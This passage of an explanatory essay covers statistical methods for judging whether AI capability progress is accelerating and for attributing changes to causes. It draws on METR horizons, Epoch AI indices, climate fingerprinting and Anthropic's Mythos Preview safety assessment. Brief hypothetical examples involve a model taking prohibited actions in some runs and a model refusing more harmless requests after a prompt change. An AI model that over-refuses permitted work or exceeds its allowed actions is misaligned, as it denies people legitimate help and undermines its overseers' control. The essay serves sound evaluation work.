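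The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. This could mean that progress did not speed up, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But the record has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change in slope.

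The study doesn't establish which growth curve is right. The researchers removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve would then perform best. On each of the three accelerating measures, several curves performed about as well as the best one. Some imply steady progress at the new pace, while others imply that the pace will keep rising.

The prediction test also has a weakness that removing data points can't reveal. Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models from the rest after everyone had seen how well reasoning models performed. The people who proposed the curve had therefore already seen the later scores, even though it was fitted without them.

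The mathematics index and most of METR's tasks cover work that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train models on. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Counting only the record-setters

Analysts often keep only models that beat every earlier one. This makes sense if they want to know what the best available model can do, but it can distort the slope.

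A model can set a record partly through luck. If 5 equally capable models have scores with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will overstate their true level by 2.3 points on average, compared with 3.7 points for 20 models. Testing 20 models instead of 5 can therefore raise the record by 1.4 points without any progress. That equals about six weeks of progress on a trend of 12 points a year, which is too little to explain a doubling of pace but could contribute to a smaller change.

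A record set by luck can also hide later progress, because the next few models drop out of the data if they score just below it. If one of those models scores well only because the test happens to suit it, the trend line will bend at the wrong date.

The choice of models to test matters too. METR says it may measure a model some time after its release or skip it, so its record-setters are only the best of the models it has tested.

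Epoch AI tried four ways of choosing the data, and its main conclusions held in all of them. The first used only record-setting models, and the second used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily versions of the record, one of which rose gradually between releases so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The numbered releases provide the most useful check because they include models that failed to set a record.

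### What an alarm is worth

A broken-line detector should also be able to distinguish a real acceleration from noise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested one on simulated data. Their paper introduced the method behind the ECI, which models a score as

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores respond to capability and σ is the logistic curve. Models that took different tests can share one scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

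In a typical simulation, about 600 models appeared over ten years, and each was tested on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks. Capability rose steadily until a chosen date and then rose faster. The researchers estimated capability from the simulated scores, searched for the best-fitting break date and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

With moderate noise and every model improving faster, the detector found a doubling of pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection speed also depends on how many models are released. At 60 models a year, 10 to 15 new ones appear in two to three months, and a single developer would take years to release that many.

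When the simulated pace never changed, the detector still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. The false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has sped up and that the detector finds 90% of real accelerations. Both numbers are assumptions. Ho and colleagues report how quickly the detector works, but not what share of real accelerations it finds. In 1,000 such situations, the detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so about 21% of its alarms would be correct.

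An alarm would be right 42% of the time at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations, 14%, and 16% of the time at the highest. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 10% for an alarm to be right half the time. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it would lower the chance of a real acceleration from 10% to about 2%. Ho and colleagues suggest using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

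On real data, the detector placed the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it. The ratio is 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2, so the detector did not raise an alarm. This is weak evidence against an acceleration, because even if the pace had exactly doubled, noise would push the estimated ratio below 2 about half the time.

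### Three doubling times from one series

METR reported different doubling times for the time horizon in January 2026, depending on the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | about 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | about 89 days | 17 times |

Over two years, the slowest of these rates gives a 13-fold increase and the fastest nearly a 300-fold one. These estimates came before METR corrected its curve-fitting in March.

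The pattern suggests acceleration, but the three rates are not independent because all of them include the models since 2024. Those models have more influence on the rate as earlier ones drop out. A shorter period also gives a less certain slope. METR first suggested in its original report that progress had sped up in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate rested on only six data points.

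Each recent data point is also uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that the latest apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

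METR (2026) explains that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But unusual tasks can also shift the results of several successive models in the same direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Testing more models on the same 14 tasks would not remove this source of error.

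The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest. If those estimates are too high, the strongest models' horizons will be too long and the recent slope too steep.

### The argument that progress is levelling off

The same data can support the opposite conclusion. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. Growth on such a curve speeds up until an inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

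The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues missed the data by about 5 minutes on a typical model, while METR's exponential curve missed by about 18. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 5 minutes hardly matters for GPT-5's horizon of about three hours, but it is larger than GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes. A fit in minutes mostly reflects the last few models because their horizons are much longer. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer their own forecast.

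Later results contradict the simple S-curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The curve passes close to the horizon of GPT-5, which came out two months after that point, so the ceiling must be below about six hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, although the lower end of its interval is just compatible with that ceiling. METR then estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR could not measure much further because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

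Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model, which is harder to rule out. It multiplies the base model's ability by a factor for reasoning, and each part follows its own S-curve. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential one until about July 2026, so we can't tell the two apart using models released before then.

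If GPT-5's three-hour horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about nine hours by July 2026. By then, reasoning would have passed the halfway point of its S-curve, so it could at most double the horizon from there. If base ability had already flattened, the two-part curve would level off below 20 hours.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements on an updated set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A horizon that long, about 40 hours, would also contradict the two-part forecast, but the evidence is second-hand and some of the increase could come from the new tasks.

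Progress may still be slower on other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show low ability, but one round of testing can't show how fast it is rising. Naam compares rates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that between June and October 2026, the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

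Several curves can fit a short record equally well and still give different forecasts. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results, including one that levels off, and found that all four fitted equally well. If growth is steadily exponential, the 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years of human work runs from mid-2031 to late 2033. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic trend, the interval runs from mid-2028 to early 2032. Neither interval accounts for the uncertainty about which curve is right.

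### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the vertical scale. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at equal intervals show acceleration in hours but steady progress in doublings. The horizon rose from 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so this update added more hours than all the progress before it. It added 1.3 doublings, compared with 9.2 between GPT-3.5, which had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and Opus 4.5.

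Using doublings assumes that a tenfold increase in task length means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They modelled the logarithm of the odds of success as

A − B × f(log t),

where A is the model's ability, t is the time a person needs, B is a constant and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as longer tasks never became easier.

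One study found that task difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of the time a task takes a human between 2 and 32 minutes, and by 1 unit per doubling after that. If models gain 0.8 units of ability a year, their horizon will go from 2 minutes to 32 in one year but only from 32 minutes to 56 in the next. The horizon appears to grow quickly and then slow down, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

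Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight-line version by all 12 of their measures, although some of the differences may have been due to chance. The improvement was greatest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

This doesn't explain away the acceleration in METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores are stretched and shifted to match METR's scale, they are almost identical to METR's logarithmic horizons (R² = 0.996). Because METR's method forces f to be straight, its points seem to follow ability more closely than they follow the task lengths in their labels. A bend in those points is therefore probably a bend in the estimated ability scores too. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they are not challenging the exponential growth.

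The same problem could return at longer task lengths. Difficulty might be flat or unusually steep beyond 30 hours, and a method that assumes a straight line would not reveal either pattern.

### What agreement between measures is worth

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, objects more generally that AI capability has no vertical axis on which every step up is the same amount of improvement. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. The ECI's units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Other curves could keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them, and therefore the slope.

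Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration could be a measurement artefact shared by the ECI and METR's horizons. Many new benchmarks since then test coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. He estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, and its trend bends near the point where models move from the very short tasks to the longer ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no bend. Lewis says this evidence is far from conclusive.

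Agreement between measures built in different ways can still be evidence of a real acceleration. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, each with its own weaknesses, and independent errors are unlikely to make all three appear to accelerate at about the same time. Suppose each measure had the same error rates as the detector in the earlier example, and all three raised an alarm. If their errors were independent, the probability of a real acceleration would rise from 21% after one alarm to 38% after two and 60% after three, but it would stay at 21% if all three shared one artefact.

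The three measures are probably only partly independent. The mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath and MATH Level 5, so the index adds little independent evidence. METR's measure is more independent because it uses its own tasks and human completion times, but it covers many of the same models. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85. By their conversion, the ECI's two slopes correspond to doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's slowest and fastest estimates. We would expect this agreement if both measures track the same real improvement, but a shared artefact could also produce it.

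Ho and colleagues checked whether models did better on benchmarks that developers report in their publicity. The advantage was 0.12 units, about a fifth of a year's progress, and was not statistically significant. But this check used only benchmarks created since 2024, so it can't show whether the switch to newer tests caused the change of pace.

A more direct test would refit the trend using only tasks that models from both before and after 2024 had attempted, leaving out any that were too easy or too hard to tell the models apart. If the bend disappeared, the change of tasks would be a likely explanation. If it remained, Lewis's artefact would be less plausible, although the units would still depend on the assumed curve.

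The analyst can avoid the problem of units by forecasting something countable, such as how many tasks on a fixed list the best model will complete by a given date. A straight trend and an accelerating one would give different numbers, and the actual count would show which was closer, whatever scale each was fitted on.

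## Working out what caused a change

Once an evaluator has shown that a change is larger than noise, she still has to find out what produced it. Climate scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They can't rerun the twentieth century without greenhouse gases, so they compare the observed record with the pattern of change that each possible cause should produce.

### Matching changes to causes

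Different causes of warming leave different patterns. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter Sun would warm both. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, treat the comparison as a regression:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u.

Here y is the list of observed changes, such as the temperature trend at each latitude and height. Each x is the list of changes a climate model predicts from one cause, and u is noise. The coefficient β is the number that a predicted pattern must be multiplied by to match the record.

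The IPCC's *Working Group I* volume of 2001 sets two tests for the coefficients. Scientists have detected a cause if the whole confidence interval for its β is above 0, and the observed effect agrees with the prediction if the interval includes 1. Jones, Stott and Mitchell (2016), in *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming*, note that scientists no longer insist on the second test if they can explain the discrepancy, because a climate model can get the pattern of an effect right but its strength wrong. Attribution also requires ruling out other plausible causes.

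Allen and Tett added a check that subtracts the fitted patterns of the listed causes from the record. If those causes explain the change, the remainder should look like ordinary noise. A larger remainder suggests that a cause is missing, a predicted pattern is wrong or the noise estimate is too low.

The noise estimate comes from control runs, which are long simulations in which none of the suspected causes changes. The real record can't provide this estimate because it is too short and the suspected causes may already have affected it. For an AI model, a null test provides the estimate, with the advantage that it measures the real system instead of a simulation.

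Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, showed how to weight the measurements. If their noise is independent, each should be weighted by its expected change divided by its noise variance. Suppose a cause is expected to raise two scores by 2 points each, and the standard errors are 1 point for the first score and 4 for the second. Adding the two changes gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.97, which is worse than the ratio of 2 from the first score alone. Hasselmann's weights give 2.06.

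He also explained why the pattern has to be specified in advance. Suppose an evaluator tracks 20 independent scores, and a cause produces a change of three standard errors in one combination of them. She has an 85% chance of detecting the change if she knows which combination to examine. The chance falls to about 36% if she can only test whether the 20 scores as a whole have moved, because that test includes the noise from the irrelevant combinations.

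### A worked example with an AI model

Suppose a deployed model starts to behave differently, and an evaluator suspects that the provider either cut the model's reasoning or added a cautious instruction to the system prompt. She still has access to the old version, so she makes each change to it separately and records the effects.

| Measure | Effect of less reasoning | Effect of cautious prompt | Observed change |
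|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | −10 points | 0 | −9 points |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | +10 points | +1 point |
| Reply length | −10% | −10% | −11% |

Suppose each observed change has a standard error of 2, and the two predicted patterns are exact. The regression gives a coefficient of 0.93 for less reasoning, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.25, which excludes zero and contains one. The coefficient for the cautious prompt is 0.13, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.45. The unexplained changes are about 0.3 on each measure, so there is no sign of a further cause, and the provider probably reduced the model's reasoning.

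Now suppose that replies had become 20% shorter instead of 11%, because the provider had also lowered the limit on reply length. The regression doesn't include the limit, so it fits the extra shortening as well as it can using the two listed causes. The coefficient for the cautious prompt rises to 0.43 and its interval no longer includes zero, which would wrongly suggest that the prompt was a cause. But the remainders are now 3.3 on each measure, and noise would produce remainders that large only about 0.4% of the time. Checking the remainders would therefore alert the evaluator that her list of causes is incomplete.

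It wouldn't reveal every missing cause. Suppose the provider had compressed the model, and this lowered mathematics accuracy and reply length by the same amounts as less reasoning would. The regression would fit well, but she would wrongly attribute the changes to less reasoning. Allen and Tett acknowledge the same limit in climate research, where no statistical analysis of a single record can identify an error in the simulated variability that looks just like the predicted human effect.

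The result can also depend on the noise estimate. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that climate models tend to overstate natural variability in most of the regions it examined, and that correcting this changes the detection results considerably. In *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026), one established method detected a human influence in only one region before such a correction, but also detected one for the globe and two other large regions after it. The remainders in these three added cases still didn't look like the assumed noise, so the extra detections are less secure than they appear. An evaluator whose null tests understate the noise risks the opposite error of detecting causes that had no effect.

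### Causes that change together

Two causes are hard to separate by regression when their effects look alike. If the two patterns have a correlation of r, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the overlap. In the example above, r is 0.5 and the standard errors are only 15% larger. At a correlation of 0.95, they are 3.2 times as large, and it would take about ten times as much data to offset the increase.

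Jones, Stott and Mitchell found this problem in the climate record. Temperatures rose by about 0.65°C per century over the period they studied. They estimate that greenhouse gases alone would have produced 0.87 to 1.22°C, and that other influences, such as sunlight-reflecting particles from pollution, offset 0.22 to 0.54°C of that warming. These ranges come from an average of many climate models and leave out uncertainty about the patterns. Estimates from individual models differ much more in how they divide the warming, although they are similar for the total human contribution.

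One reason is that the patterns differ between models. The models' simulated responses to greenhouse gases correlate with one another at between 0.68 and 0.97, while those to the other human influences correlate at between −0.35 and 0.87. Combining the human influences into one pattern gives a more stable estimate, but assumes that the model simulates their relative strengths correctly.

Causes are harder to separate across successive AI models, because developers tend to increase computing power, improve the training data and lengthen the reasoning at about the same time. A linear regression on seven releases, with an intercept and one effect for each of these three factors, has four unknowns, which leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Adding three more factors would make the regression fit perfectly, whatever had caused the improvement.

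Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved faster than others. Reasoning may have caused the faster progress, but models that reason also tend to be newer, with more recent data and more computing power. The finding therefore supports a claim about the combined effect of these changes, just as the climate record supports a claim about human influence as a whole.

### How much a change contributed to rare events

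Climate scientists use a different method for single events such as heatwaves. They estimate the probability of an event at least as extreme in the world as it is, p₁, and in a simulated world without the suspected cause, p₀. They then calculate

probability ratio = p₁/p₀

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀/p₁.

In 2004, Peter Stott and two colleagues applied this approach to the 2003 European heatwave. They concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a heatwave, which corresponds to an attributable fraction of at least one half. They did not claim that human influence had caused the heatwave outright.

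Both formulas also work for incidents involving AI models. Suppose a new version of a model takes a prohibited action in 6 of 1,000 runs, and the old version in 2 of 1,000 runs of the same tasks. The probability ratio is 3 and the attributable fraction is 67%, so the change of version appears to account for about four of the new version's six incidents.

The 95% interval for the ratio, calculated by the exact method for small counts, runs from about 0.5 to 30, so the new version could be anywhere from about half as risky as the old one to 30 times as risky. The attributable fraction runs from −87% to 97%, where a negative value means the change prevented incidents. If the same rates persisted over 2,500 runs of each version, giving 15 incidents for the new version and 5 for the old, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 1.04 and 10.5. A test with 80% power to detect a true ratio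 of 3 would need about 4,000 runs of each version.

The attributable fraction describes the six incidents as a group and doesn't identify which four were due to the new version. It can also understate the new version's role. Suppose the developer had fixed the fault behind the old version's two incidents, and an unrelated fault in the new version had caused all six of the later ones. The formula would still give 67%, when the correct figure would be 100%. Reading the transcripts could reveal this, because the two versions would fail in different ways.

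### Designs that isolate a cause

AI developers can do experiments that climate scientists can't. A developer that has kept an old version of a model can run it on today's tasks, thousands of times if necessary. The developer can also replace a single component and leave everything else unchanged.

The simplest design changes one component at a time, as Anthropic did when it removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt. This works well if the components act independently. Suppose a provider has changed both the weights and the system prompt, and the evaluator measures how often each combination of old and new versions refuses harmless requests.

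| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 5% | 8% |
| New weights | 7% | 16% |

Refusals have risen by 11 points. Adding only the new weights to the old product raises refusals by 2 points, and adding only the new prompt raises them by 3, which leaves 6 points unexplained. Restoring only the old weights in the new product lowers refusals by 8 points, and restoring only the old prompt lowers them by 9, which together exceed the whole rise. The totals differ because the new prompt raises refusals more with the new weights than with the old ones.

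There is no uniquely correct way to divide the 6 shared points. Averaging the two starting points assigns 5 of the 11 points to the weights and 6 to the prompt, but reporting all four rates is more informative. With 1,000 requests per combination, the standard error of the 6-point interaction is 1.8 points, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. Interactions can be much larger, as Kaplan found when reasoning hid nearly all the effect of harmful training. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly, and five components with two versions each already have 32.

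A developer can't swap out some causes of a change. A training method, for example, affects weights throughout the model, so testing it requires a second model trained the same way but without the suspected ingredient. Kaplan's copies trained only on correct medical advice served as this comparison, like the placebo group in a drug trial.

One trained copy of each kind may not be enough, because results vary from one training run to the next. If retraining produces a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated for their Greek models, the difference between two single copies has a standard error of 6.2 points. Comparing them would reliably detect only effects of about 17 points or more. For the largest models, even one extra training run may be too expensive. Developers can run the experiment on smaller models instead, but then they must assume that the cause has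 the same effect at full scale.

If nobody can run an experiment, it can help to find a comparison series that the suspected cause did not affect but other influences would have. The evaluator subtracts the change in that series from the change she wants to explain. Suppose a provider adds an instruction to its chat application but not to its API. Over the same month, the success rate falls from 80% to 74% in the application and from 80% to 78% through the API. The estimated effect of the instruction is a fall of 4 percentage points, because whatever lowered the API's score by 2 points probably affected the application too.

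With 1,000 separate questions for each of the four rates, the standard error is 2.6 points, so this fall could still be due to chance. The method also assumes that the two series would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The evaluator can't verify this directly, but she can check whether the series moved together in earlier months.

Scores from other developers' models can serve as a comparison for claims about one company's progress. If every developer's scores began rising faster in the same month, the cause would probably be something they share, such as new benchmarks or published research. A change in only one company's scores would more likely have a cause inside that company, though there could still be many possible causes.

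### The bend at Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether AI was accelerating its own AI research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Its system card for Mythos Preview says that automated research tasks had previously helped to rule out such a speedup, but that recent models passed so many of them that the tasks no longer provided evidence either way.

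Anthropic used AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted lines with a single bend to the scores of its own record-setting models, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. The ratio depended heavily on where the line was allowed to bend.

| Bend placed at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
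|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio depends on a single model, because only Mythos Preview lies beyond the bend. The later slope therefore depends on the two months between the announcements. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9.

The score itself is also uncertain. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic describes the error bars as quite large. The true uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks is probably larger still, because Anthropic calculated the bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items produces only half the variation that a fresh sample of items would. AECI is more complicated than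 an average, so that factor is approximate here.

Anthropic concludes that its trend bent upwards in the period leading to Mythos Preview. This model was probably above the earlier trend, but the evidence that the company had moved to a lasting faster pace is much weaker. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the new slope will continue.

### Why Anthropic credited people

Anthropic argues that measuring overall progress is a good first step, because AI can't have accelerated progress if progress hasn't accelerated. This is mostly right, but AI could speed up progress while something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows it down, so the overall rate might not rise. A short record may also miss an acceleration. In this case there was a bend, so the company had to explain it.

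Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews in which the people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview confirmed that they had done so without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Interviews can be good evidence about a specific discovery, since the people involved know where the idea came from and who tested it. Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish. It gave external reviewers more information, but the system card does not report whether they accepted the claim.

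The interviews cover only the gains that Anthropic could identify. AI assistance might have saved a little time on thousands of ordinary tasks, which nobody would remember as a contribution to a particular advance. The researchers also can't observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that people made the main discoveries than that AI had no effect on the pace of progress.

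Anthropic also correctly points out that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI contribution to it would have come from earlier models. The bend therefore can't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up later work, which was the most important question for the safety decision.

On that question, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the safety policy, judged that the model was not close to replacing research staff, particularly senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software. One in 18 is 6%, but even if the respondents were a random sample of staff, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 27%.

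Anthropic had also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only the positive claims. Following up striking successes will usually make them look smaller, and checking only those claims could not reveal contributions that people had overlooked.

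### How much staff speed-up would double the pace

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI assistance. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4 times. The company still estimates that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It says doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times.

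Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold speed-up of the work would already make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. The disagreement is easier to see if we assume that

pace multiplier = (productivity multiplier)ᵉ,

where e measures how strongly progress depends on staff output.

| | e | Pace at 4× productivity | Productivity needed for 2× pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3× | 40× |
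| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.75× | 5.6× |

Anthropic's 40 and Greenblatt's 1.75 determine the other figures in the table. Anthropic was fairly close to its threshold by Greenblatt's estimate but far from it by its own. The formula is a simplification, since a shortage of computing power might make e smaller as productivity rises. Neither side has measured e by changing staff productivity and observing the effect on progress, so e remains the main uncertainty.

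The survey can't settle the matter either. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, it was an informal, optional poll on the company's messaging service, with 130 responses. People chose from fixed answers, and the question gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which may have influenced them. Anthropic cautions against treating such quick reactions as reliable. The question was also about each team's core projects, which may have sped up more than planning and coordination.

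The baseline also matters. Staff compared working with Mythos Preview to working without AI, but earlier models were already helping them, and the old trend includes that help. If earlier models had doubled productivity, Mythos Preview would have doubled it again to reach 4 times the level without AI. Progress would then be about 14% faster than the old trend with Anthropic's value of e, or 32% faster with Greenblatt's, both well short of a doubling.

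The same arithmetic applies to the bend. If earlier models doubled staff productivity while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview, and had given no help before then, they could explain an acceleration of 14 to 32%. Even the lower slope ratio implies an acceleration of 86%, so AI assistance could have contributed to the bend, but something else would have to account for most of it.

### What Opus 4.7 added

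Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Its system card compares both models with a straight line through the index scores of the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. The figure in the Mythos Preview card was 15.7, and the two probably differ because Anthropic had updated the data behind the index. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the line, within the trend's error bars, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At 13.6 points a year, these leads equal about one month and five months of progress.

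Opus 4.7's result is useful evidence against a faster pace across all of Anthropic's models. If they had all followed the steeper line of 28.8 points a year since Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 would have been about 5 points above the old trend. It was about 4 points below that level.

The result fits an explanation specific to Mythos Preview, such as greater size. According to leaked material, the model was part of a new tier above the Opus models, and Greenblatt speculates that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Either change could produce a single jump, after which progress would continue at the old rate. Anthropic has not published the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders can't test this explanation.

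Opus 4.7 is an imperfect comparison because Anthropic may have used Mythos Preview's outputs to train it. If so, the gains behind the larger model also reached the smaller one, and Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the trend without them. Anthropic's method also excludes any model that fails to set a record, so Opus 4.7 doesn't affect the slope ratio, even though it is one of the most informative models for interpreting that ratio.

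We can learn very little from Opus 4.7 about whether Mythos Preview accelerated research. Anthropic staff first had wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 51 days before the Opus 4.7 announcement. Even if the pace of research had doubled that day and every improvement had gone straight into the new model, Opus 4.7 would have gained only 1.9 extra points. With an observed lead of 1 point and the error bars around it, we can't distinguish a doubled pace from no acceleration.

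A later model would provide a better test. If the pace had doubled on 24 February and stayed doubled, a model released six months later would be about 7 points above the old line, which is more than Mythos Preview's lead. A result close to the line would be good evidence against a doubling, if the new model was comparable in size and cost. A result well above the line would leave the cause uncertain, because the company would also have acquired more computing power and staff by then.

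Anthropic could measure AI's contribution more directly by randomly assigning research tasks to be done with or without its newest model. The difference in completion times would replace the staff's own estimates of their productivity, which is one of the two numbers on which the answer depends. The dispute over e would remain, because the experiment would not show how productivity translates into overall progress.

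Ideally, an independent group would run that experiment. Anthropic chose the benchmarks and the possible break dates, interviewed its own employees and decided whether its model had crossed a threshold in its own policy. It published results that didn't favour its conclusion, including the 4.28 ratio, and said it held the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. But outsiders can't check the interviews, and they can't recalculate AECI without the internal benchmark scores, so they largely have to trust Anthropic's claim that people caused the bend.
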